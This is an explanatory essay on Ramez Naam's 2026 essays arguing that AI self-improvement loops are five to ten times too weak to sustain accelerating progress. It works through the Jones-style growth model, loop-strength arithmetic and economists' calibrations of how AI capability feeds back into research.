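# Ramez Naam's argument that AI self-improvement faces diminishing returns

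## What did Ramez Naam argue, and what is the dispute about?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces the next, better AI systems. It has already begun in a modest sense. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that its Claude models had written 80 percent of the company's merged code. The dispute is about where this process leads. Many people in the AI industry expect a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces still better AI sooner. In autumn 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam published three essays arguing against that expectation. He accepts that AI now helps to improve AI, but claims that the help weakens at every stage of the loop, so that on present evidence the loop cannot sustain itself.

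### The idea of an intelligence explosion

The expectation dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes, that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later popularized the term recursive self-improvement. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, cites a 2008 blog post as early writing on the idea. In that post, the AI's task is to redesign its own cognitive algorithms. People now use the term more loosely, mostly for a model that works on its successor by writing code and running experiments alongside human researchers.

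An intelligence explosion now means a runaway rise in AI capability that ends in superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In the strict mathematical sense, capability goes to infinity in finite time. If capability doubled in a year, then again in six months, then in three, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within two years. Naam mostly tests a more modest condition that an explosion would have to meet first, that AI progress could keep accelerating after human labour, computing power and other outside inputs had stopped growing.

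Good's argument does not show that machines would improve quickly or by much. If each machine can design a better one, the machines keep improving, but each improvement could be smaller than the last. The science fiction author and mathematician Vernor Vinge supplied the missing claim in 1993, when he wrote that smarter-than-human entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam singled out that sentence as the key one and called the scenario built on it almost certainly wrong.

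### Naam's earlier objection

Naam is a computer scientist, clean-energy investor and science fiction author who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, according to the introduction to *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), an interview on his website. He has opposed the idea of a sudden takeoff since at least February 2014. That month, a fellow writer, Hertling (2014), published *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a rebuttal to an essay on the singularity that Naam had first written for the novelist Charlie Stross's blog.

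That essay turned on how quickly the difficulty of a problem grows with its size. Suppose the effort needed to design a mind rises with the square of that mind's intelligence, and suppose a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team together. The AI has twice the team's brainpower to spend, so it can build a successor better than itself by a factor of the square root of two, or about 40 percent. That successor has only 40 percent more brainpower than its maker had, so the machine it builds in turn is better by the square root of 1.4, about 19 percent. The gains go on shrinking, and their product is a single doubling:

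2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

Every machine in the series designs a better one, just as Good required, and nothing explodes.

Naam used the square only as an analogy. He took it from computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods need computing time that grows with the square of the problem's size, and he had no measurement of how hard it is to design a mind. The ceiling also depends on an unstated assumption that each generation works for the same length of time and starts from nothing. If the work accumulated instead, intelligence in the same example would keep rising at a steady rate, which still would not be a takeoff.

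His other example was an actual feedback loop. Intel uses tens of thousands of people, and perhaps millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. The loop helped drive Moore's law, the regular doubling in what a chip can do, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Hertling didn't claim that Naam was wrong, but compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilizations, where the answer depends on a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

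Naam's prediction in the early essay that there would be little work on strong AI has held up poorly. He tied strong AI to sentience and saw no commercial reason to build it.

### Three essays in 2026

Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on 27 September on Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith. Smith had debated recursive self-improvement (RSI) with him at length in private, then persuaded him to write up his side. The incentives had changed since Naam's earlier writing. Smith's introduction reproduces a post about the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who had described AI that does AI research as the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell. Naam had previously reasoned from chemistry, but now there was an actual self-improvement loop to measure. He concluded that it would have to be roughly five to ten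 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam published the second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), on the same blog on 19 October. He restates his September conclusion, writing that "today's feedback loop is probably too weak", and then considers whether running many AI agents at once might make up for what a single model lacks, a possibility he had not examined closely before. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a program for running code, and a company can run many copies at the same time. Naam argues that additional agents add speed more than they add the ability to solve harder problems.

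On 21 November, Naam published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) on his own site. It is about the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Length is measured by how long a human would need for the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known chart of task horizons. Forecasters extend that chart into the future, sometimes using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Naam compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At 80 percent success, the horizons he derived from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

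Naam does not accuse anyone of bad faith over this gap. He points out that benchmarks need tasks a machine can mark as passed or failed, which favours tidy problems over the messier ones in ordinary research. Forecasters had nothing better to use until companies released internal data. However, the comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures. Anthropic is also the company whose models METR found in November to be speeding up AI progress. Naam mentions that finding and complains that Anthropic made METR redact the strongest evidence for it. The complaint is fair, but the missing evidence does not support his argument either.

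### Where the loop loses strength

Diminishing returns are the common theme of Naam's essays. An input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less output than the one before, as the tenth editor of a manuscript improves it less than the first did. Naam argues that there is a loss at each step of the self-improvement loop, in which AI work leads to useful research, research to better algorithms, better algorithms to more capable AI, and more capable AI to more and better AI work.

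The first loss comes between AI activity and research. Naam recounted in October that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Its models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than he had expected from their coding scores. Neither multiple measures the quality of the AI's work. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas and code, so researchers who use far more tokens may still have to wait for chips. But the reason hardly matters to Naam's argument, because waiting for chips also keeps AI work from turning into research.

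Algorithms themselves become harder to improve as research progresses, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and likewise concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

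Then the algorithms have to make AI more capable. A better algorithm lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less computing power, so its effect is much like that of owning more computers. Naam finds steeply diminishing returns here too, both in training a model and in the time a finished model spends working on a problem, so just keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Some of the new model's help therefore goes into maintaining that pace. Naam notes that Anthropic has reported that more powerful AI was key to doing so.

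These losses compound. In an invented example, a 10 percent increase in AI work yields 5 percent more useful research, which improves algorithms by 2.5 percent, which makes the next model 1.25 percent more capable. If that model then contributes 1.25 percent more work, the second cycle starts with an eighth of the increase that started the first. Each cycle still adds something, so the loop amplifies the effect of adding people, money and chips from outside, but its gains fade when no more are added.

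Progress could accelerate despite diminishing returns. Even if each doubling in algorithmic efficiency required more research than the last, progress could still speed up if each doubling increased the supply of AI research by more than the requirement rose. The outcome depends on the relative size of those two increases. Naam also claims that fully autonomous AI researchers would not eliminate diminishing returns. He is right that automation does not make the next discovery easier, but it could remove other losses, such as time spent waiting for a human to step in. The argument then depends on how much this would strengthen the self-improvement loop.

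### What the two sides disagree about

Naam still expects AI progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. He holds that narrow superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in some fields only, is already here. In September he writes that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and he may well be doing the same. His conclusion is about present data and the near future. He leaves room for breakthroughs, and in October he promises to recalibrate as new evidence comes in. Lambert had taken a similar position in March, arguing that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

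Over the same autumn, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the opposite direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then compress so much progress into one year that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He expects AI research to follow the pattern of mathematics, where AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, one of a handful of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel attributes such leaps to checkable answers, which let a model practice thousands of times. In the passages that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research is checkable in the same way.

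These forecasts are partly compatible. Naam's argument allows that AI could match human experts in every field by 2030 without a self-sustaining loop, given enough money and computing power. He and Patel mainly disagree about Patel's compressed year. Naam thinks research inside AI companies is messier than the tasks models practise on, and that its returns diminish too fast for that to happen. Patel thinks this research is close enough to mathematics for the same sudden rise to happen again.

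Some of the public argument treats these questions as one. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on a chart in which Anthropic tracked how much of its work AI had taken over, distinguished between delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making progress faster, and an intelligence explosion. None of these guarantees the next. His precedent is software, where AI writes practically all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He admits that a precedent from one industry cannot rule out a different outcome in AI research, but it does count against reading Anthropic's 80 percent figure as a sign that an intelligence explosion is close.

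Smith, who gave Naam a platform, does not endorse his conclusion. In September he called himself agnostic, because the case rests on many assumptions and people will have to wait and see. He also doubts that the answer matters much in practice. Models already exceed humans in many respects and are still improving quickly, so he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not an explosion comes in 2027. He repeated this doubt when he introduced the October essay. On 20 November he went further, questioning whether the intelligence explosion, which dominates the talk about AI safety that he hears in San Francisco, is the right thing to discuss at all. He may well be right about where AI will end up, but the timing still matters to governments, which would have fourteen years to prepare for such machines in one case and only one year in the other.

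## How strong must the feedback loop be to sustain itself?

Naam claims that the self-improvement loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He takes the threshold for self-sustaining improvement from a model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Two of them explained in a note for METR (2026) that they want to forecast how capable AI will become, and so need to know whether to expect an acceleration. In the model, whether progress accelerates depends on a single inequality.

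### Research without AI

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in which the ideas that researchers add each year depend on how much research they do and how many ideas they already have. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which they write as A. This is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700.

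With L for the amount of research labour, a common form of the model is:

yearly increase in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The exponents in this formula are elasticities, meaning each gives the percentage by which the output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. If λ is 0.4, having 1 percent more researchers raises the yearly increase in A by 0.4 percent. If β is 0.5, the exponent on A is also 0.5, so a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly increase by 0.5 percent.

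Past progress makes researchers more productive, but not by enough to keep the growth rate steady. Suppose A stands at 100 and a team adds 10 a year, which is growth of 10 percent. By the time A reaches 200, the same team adds about 14 a year, which is growth of only 7 percent. To keep growing at 10 percent, the team would have to add 20. The yearly increase would have to double whenever A doubles, which requires an elasticity of exactly 1.

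### Below, at and above 1

If the number of researchers never changes, the path of growth depends on e, the elasticity of the yearly increase with respect to A. If e is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If e equals 1, growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain every year. If e is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

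The difference is clearest in the time A takes to double. Each doubling adds twice as much to A as the one before, but the yearly increase is 2^e times as large, so the doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^e, or 2^(1−e), times as long.

At e = 0.6, each doubling takes about 1.32 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the eleventh takes 16 years, and the first ten take 47 years in total. At e = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first again takes a year, the eleventh takes three months, and the first ten take less than six years in total.

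At e = 1.2, A also reaches infinity on a definite date. The doubling times, in years, add up as follows:

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … ≈ 7.7

Each doubling takes the same fraction of the time the previous one took, so even infinitely many doublings would take no more than 7.7 years in total. At e = 0.6, each doubling takes longer than the one before and the total time has no limit, so A keeps growing but is finite at every date.

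If each doubling takes half as long as the last, e equals 2. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. In it, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computing speed also doubles how fast they work.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which retells Solomonoff's example, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. One obstacle is that an AI company has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one, whereas the formula lets improvements compound continuously. If this cycle cannot get shorter than a week, for example, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Progress could still get faster without limit. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 and so on eventually exceeds every exponential, but A remains finite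 at every date. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense therefore requires cycle times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period, which is not necessary for self-sustaining acceleration, the condition that Naam tests.

### Adding AI to the loop

In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, e is well below 1. Firms kept up steady growth only by putting more and more effort into research. AI might be different because better AI, unlike better seed, can do some of the research.

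Cunningham and colleagues add this second route to the Jones model. Capability, C, depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, which they hold fixed for the moment. Capability then joins human labour as an input to research. An improvement in A now affects the next improvement directly, as in the Jones model, and also by way of C. The total elasticity is the sum of the two effects:

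e = direct effect of A + (response of improvement to C × response of C to A)

The elasticities along the second route multiply because each one acts on the result of the one before. Suppose 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability raises the yearly increase in A by 0.2 percent. The route then contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to e. Adding a direct effect of 0.5 brings e to 0.6, so progress still slows when the outside inputs stop growing.

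It is hard to measure how strongly the yearly increase responds to capability, since AI systems have only recently begun to contribute much. The economists get around this by adding an intermediate quantity, research effort, or R, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute that experiments use. Capability raises research effort, and research effort improves algorithms. The condition e > 1 becomes:

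direct effect of A + (response of improvement to R × response of R to C × response of C to A) > 1

Subtract the direct effect from both sides, then divide by what is left on the right. The result is a product of three terms:

[response of improvement to R ÷ (1 − direct effect of A)] × response of R to C × response of C to A > 1

This product is the loop strength. The division is valid only if the direct effect of A is below 1. Otherwise, progress would accelerate even without help from AI.

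The term in square brackets is the return to research. In the Jones model it is λ/β, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* makes the same comparison by asking whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The return is 1 if both double every year, and 0.5 if effort doubles every year but efficiency doubles every two years.

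The rearrangement is useful because historical data exist for both growth rates. But it assumes that an additional unit of effort from AI runs into the same difficulties as a unit from people did. This assumption cannot be checked against past data, and AI researchers may turn out to be better or worse than people at finding the ideas that remain.

### Loop strength and total elasticity are different numbers

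It is easy to confuse the loop strength with e, because both have to exceed 1. They also cross 1 together, but everywhere else they differ. With β for 1 minus the direct effect of A, the relation is:

e − 1 = β × (loop strength − 1)

In the example above, suppose that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so the return to research is 0.8. If 1 percent more capability adds 0.5 percent to research effort, the loop strength is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, although e is 0.6. This loop is five times too weak to sustain itself, at the optimistic end of Naam's range. The product of the three terms would have to be five times larger, but that does not mean AI progress is at a fifth of some critical speed. Each doubling takes only 1.32 times as long as the last. Someone who mistook 0.2 for the total elasticity would expect 1.74 times, and therefore a much more abrupt stall than the model implies.

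### Why full automation does not guarantee an explosion

Full automation of AI research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, although I. J. Good treated it as sufficient in 1965, as do some recent writers. In the formula, automation mainly affects how strongly research effort responds to capability. The return to research is a separate term, and a low return can keep the product below 1 even if humans do none of the work.

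Trammell (2026) describes the simplest fully automated loop in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Once AI can do all of the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. These researchers find better algorithms, which make room for more researchers. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then produces 1 percent more research effort, so the response of effort to capability and the response of capability to efficiency multiply to 1. Whether the loop sustains itself then depends only on the return to research, λ/β. It does if λ is greater than β, which means that the benefit of additional researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

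The table compares the partly automated example with two fully automated ones. All the values are invented, and β is 0.5 throughout.

| Who does the research | λ | Loop strength | Total elasticity, e | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with some help from AI | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.32 times |
| AI only | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.07 times |
| AI only | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.87 times |

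Full automation makes the feedback loop four times as strong when λ is 0.4, but still leaves it below 1. When λ is 0.7, progress accelerates. Humans don't limit progress in either case. The outcomes differ because adding more AI researchers helps more when λ is higher.

This supports Naam's claim that full autonomy does not remove diminishing returns, but it does not show that they are strong enough to prevent an explosion. The calculation may understate the feedback because it counts only additional copies of an AI researcher, and better algorithms could also make each copy smarter. If 1 percent better algorithms raised research effort by 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent, a return of 0.8 would bring the loop to exactly 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the copies-only model as something of a lower bound, because a company could always devote some of its research to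 intelligence rather than efficiency.

### What a loop below 1 can still do

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) looked for a threshold of this kind before economists did. It used the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The threshold depended on k, the average number of neutrons that came from the fissions one neutron caused. The physicists pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose after each pull, then levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky called the corresponding outcomes for AI an "intelligence fizzle" if k is below 1, a "combustion" if it is slightly above 1 and an "explosion" if it is much greater.

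He did not mean this as an argument by analogy. The resemblance is poor above the threshold, where neutrons multiply at a steady rate but AI progress in the economists' model would keep speeding up. Below the threshold, the arithmetic is the same. An added unit produces k more units, which produce k² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1−k) including the original. A loop of strength 0.2 multiplies what people put in by 1.25, and one of strength 0.8 by five.

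For AI, the pace of progress depends on how fast the outside inputs grow. If a company keeps increasing its staff and compute at a constant rate, a loop with a constant strength of 0.8 would eventually make algorithms improve five times as fast as they would without the loop. AI progress would accelerate while the loop strengthened from 0.2 to 0.8, perhaps for years, but it still would not be self-sustaining.

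A one-time jump in research effort can also speed up progress for a long time. Suppose automation raises research effort tenfold overnight in the fully automated loop of strength 0.8. With λ at 0.4, algorithms then improve about 2.5 times as fast. Progress starts slowing immediately, but each doubling of A takes only 7 percent longer than the last, so A rises 10,000-fold before the pace falls back to its level before the jump. If a doubling took a year before automation, this takes less than nine years.

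None of this contradicts Naam, who expects very rapid progress without a runaway. But it means that a loop strength below 1 offers only limited reassurance about safety. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast as people could manage but never gets any faster. Society would have to deal with a decade's worth of progress each year, even though the shape of the curve had not changed.

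### The loop through revenue and chips

So far, the amount of compute has been an outside input. But better AI earns money and attracts investment, and AI companies spend much of this on chips. Cunningham and colleagues extend the model to include this economic feedback. More capable AI raises output, which can mean a company's revenue or an economy's GDP. Higher output pays for more compute and data, which make AI more capable.

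The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes a sum:

loop through algorithms + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1

The strength of the loop through algorithms is the product of the three terms described earlier. The loop through training compute does not involve better algorithms, because a company can sell access to a model, buy more chips with the revenue and train a larger model by the same method. Research compute includes both the chips used for experiments and the chips that run the AI researchers.

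These additions can matter a great deal. Suppose the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.2, a fifth of what it needs to sustain itself. If 1 percent more training compute improves the models enough to bring in 0.6 percent more revenue, and the company's chip purchases grow in proportion to its revenue, this adds 0.6. Better algorithms would also bring in more revenue, some of which would go to research compute. If compute accounts for half of the 0.8 return to research, this adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is 1.04, so the whole system just sustains itself.

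These numbers are also invented, but economists who study AI take the possibility seriously. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out the general theory behind this sum and ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research but automates only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity still occurs within six years. In a review of the economics of AI, Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating research alone may not transform growth, whereas fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically.

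Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated the chance that loops of this kind would sustain accelerating progress. They put it at about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology alone, and about 80 percent for the production of more chips. These are judgments rather than measurements, but the researchers considered the software loop the least likely to work, even though it is the one people usually have in mind when they talk about an intelligence explosion.

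Naam's five-to-ten-fold shortfall concerns the software loop, so it does not rule out an acceleration through revenue and chip factories. But the inequality concerns only whether growth accelerates, not how soon. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower because factories and power stations take years to build, whereas a company can deploy a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it. An acceleration through these loops would fit badly with the idea of superintelligence within months. AI companies currently pay for their expansion mostly with investors' money rather than revenue, so the funding part of the loop could also strengthen or weaken with expectations, even if the technology stayed the same.

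### The elasticities can change

All the examples so far used fixed elasticities. An actual research programme would change the elasticities as it progressed, so the loop could cross the threshold in either direction.

Bottlenecks are the most obvious reason the feedback loop might weaken. If AI researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments, gains in capability increase research effort by less. How much less depends on whether the researchers can substitute thinking for experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their model, but the evidence did not settle the question.

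Trammell points to another limit that standard growth models leave out. In these models, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast at any moment, even if each additional one helps less than the last. He considers this implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, its productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, often in several rounds. AI research has the same problem, because some computations have to wait for the results of others. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing and combining their work. If these tools improve fast enough to keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion takes longer.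 If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it rise forever.

Better algorithms might also start to add less capability than before, for example if good training data ran short. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while capability did not. Cunningham and colleagues think capability has so far responded to algorithmic efficiency at a roughly constant rate, because it has risen in a nearly straight line with each multiplication of training compute. They also consider accelerations that stay confined to a few skills, or that end once AI has perfected the algorithms it is good at improving.

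GPT-1 and GPT-2 were of little use to researchers, so the step from one to the other helped research much less than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that research effort is probably becoming more responsive to AI capability, which would strengthen the loop. They roughly estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself today, but they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

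A measurement of the feedback loop is therefore evidence mainly about the period when it was taken. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on the entire future relation between capability and improvement, which no finite amount of data can reveal without strong assumptions about its form. An elasticity below 1 is limited evidence against an explosion, and one above 1 is limited evidence for it. The trend in the elasticity also matters, as does how much companies can shorten the time between AI generations.

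## How did Naam conclude that the loop is five to ten times too weak?

In October, Naam called his estimate of a five- to tenfold shortfall a "tentative calibration". Calibrating a model means choosing values for its terms from whatever data exist. Cunningham and colleagues had already calibrated the same model, and their rough estimate was that the loop has a little over half the strength it needs, whereas Naam's figure implies a tenth to a fifth.

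### The threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence for one of the three terms in the loop strength, the response of research effort to AI capability. They put in values for the other two and calculated how large the third would have to be for the product of all three to reach 1.

For the return to research, they divided the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They took the first rate from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, so efficiency triples. Research effort is an average over staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff numbers at leading AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the economists assumed that effort triples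 too. The model uses continuous growth rates, in which a tripling is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10:

return to research ≈ ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

The round number is the ratio of two rough estimates that happen to match. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the return separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Its estimates were very uncertain and fell on both sides of 1.

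To find how capability responds to algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the compute used to train them. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). They assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as multiplying compute by the same factor, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points.

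The elasticity of 6.5 is much larger than the values of 0.5 in the earlier examples because of the scale used to measure capability. The economists define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so a one-point rise in the score is a large increase in capability. On a scale with smaller steps, capability would respond less to algorithms, research effort would respond more to capability, and the product of the two elasticities would stay the same.

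With these values, the condition becomes:

1 × response of research effort to capability × 6.5 > 1

The response has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

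Research effort has to triple each year for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling, and the better algorithms add about 7 ECI points a year. If each point raised research effort by 15.4 percent, those points would triple it on their own, and the company could stop hiring and buying chips without slowing down.

### Where the 9 percent comes from

To see how close AI companies are to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, and an influential one had found that it slowed them down. The economists therefore started from no gain at all. For the end of the period they used a survey in Anthropic's system card, or technical report, for Claude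 Mythos Preview, in which engineers put their gain from using Claude at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, this gives:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent per point

Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. In the yearly version, 7 points at this rate would multiply research effort by less than 1.9, but it needs to triple. To sustain the loop over these 16 points, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

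The economists consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Even a true fourfold gain in engineers' speed would not make research four times as productive if experiments still had to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies effort by only the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. The return then falls from 9 percent per point to 3 percent.

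The two halves of the calculation also do not quite match, because the survey comes from the report on Mythos Preview while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. This mismatch matters less than the weight of labour. As an average for the period, 9 percent is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

### What Naam's figure implies

A loop that is five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If the other terms keep the economists' values, each ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, research effort would have risen by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

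Naam refers readers to the eighth part of his September essay for the arithmetic. Neither the opening of that essay nor his October summary gives the inputs, so the roughly three- to sixfold difference between his result and the economists' remains unexplained.

Naam's method can't be inferred from his result, because different changes to the economists' calculation lead to the same range. Adjusting for labour's share of costs alone lowers the loop strength from 0.56 to 0.19. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, much less than Anthropic's engineers reported. Using a twofold gain with the same adjustment gives 0.09.

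Another approach starts from a method that the economists describe but do not use to get their 9 percent. It treats a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a less capable one. From a 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference compute, they infer that one ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. How much this adds to research effort depends on how much AI labour matters to research, which they measure by its share of research spending. They reason that a company that spends its money well will keep buying each input until another dollar would do as much good spent on any other input.

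No AI company has published that share. If it were 10 percent, an ECI point would add 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and the loop strength would be 0.1 to 0.2. The 10 percent is invented, so the match with Naam's range may be a coincidence. The trade-off used in the calculation is also uncertain, because the economists derived it from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. Still, given these calculations, Naam's range seems a reasonable reading of the evidence on this one term, and arguably a better one than 9 percent.

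But the spending share is rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August used more than $600 of inference a day. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that the figure for the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI calculated its August figures at the prices it charges outside customers, which may be well above its own costs.

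If inference rose to 30 percent of research spending, the same method would give a loop strength of 0.3 to 0.6. For the loop strength to reach 1, inference would have to exceed half of research spending, even if an ECI point were worth the full 30 percent of additional compute.

### Changing one input at a time

The table shows how the economists' result changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Every row uses the gain of about 9 percent per ECI point. The economists did not do these calculations.

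| Input changed | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength at about 9% per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 0.21 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 0.64 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 1.18 |
| Inference compute is a tenth of research spending and grows 100-fold a year | 20% | 0.43 |
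| Better algorithms raise capability half as much | 31% | 0.28 |

All four alternative growth rates come from research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The economists' own value of 3 is also for pretraining. Estimates that cover every stage of development are higher. A 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and colleagues gives 3.5-fold, and a 2026 article by Ho gives tenfold.

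The choice between these estimates can reverse the conclusion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the return to research is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to 7 percent. The 9 percent estimate would then mean that the loop already sustains itself. Estimates for every stage are also better in principle, because the ECI scores finished models and companies now do a great deal of work on the later stages. But the two estimates of this kind differ almost threefold, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that outsiders have had little reliable data on training compute since 2024.

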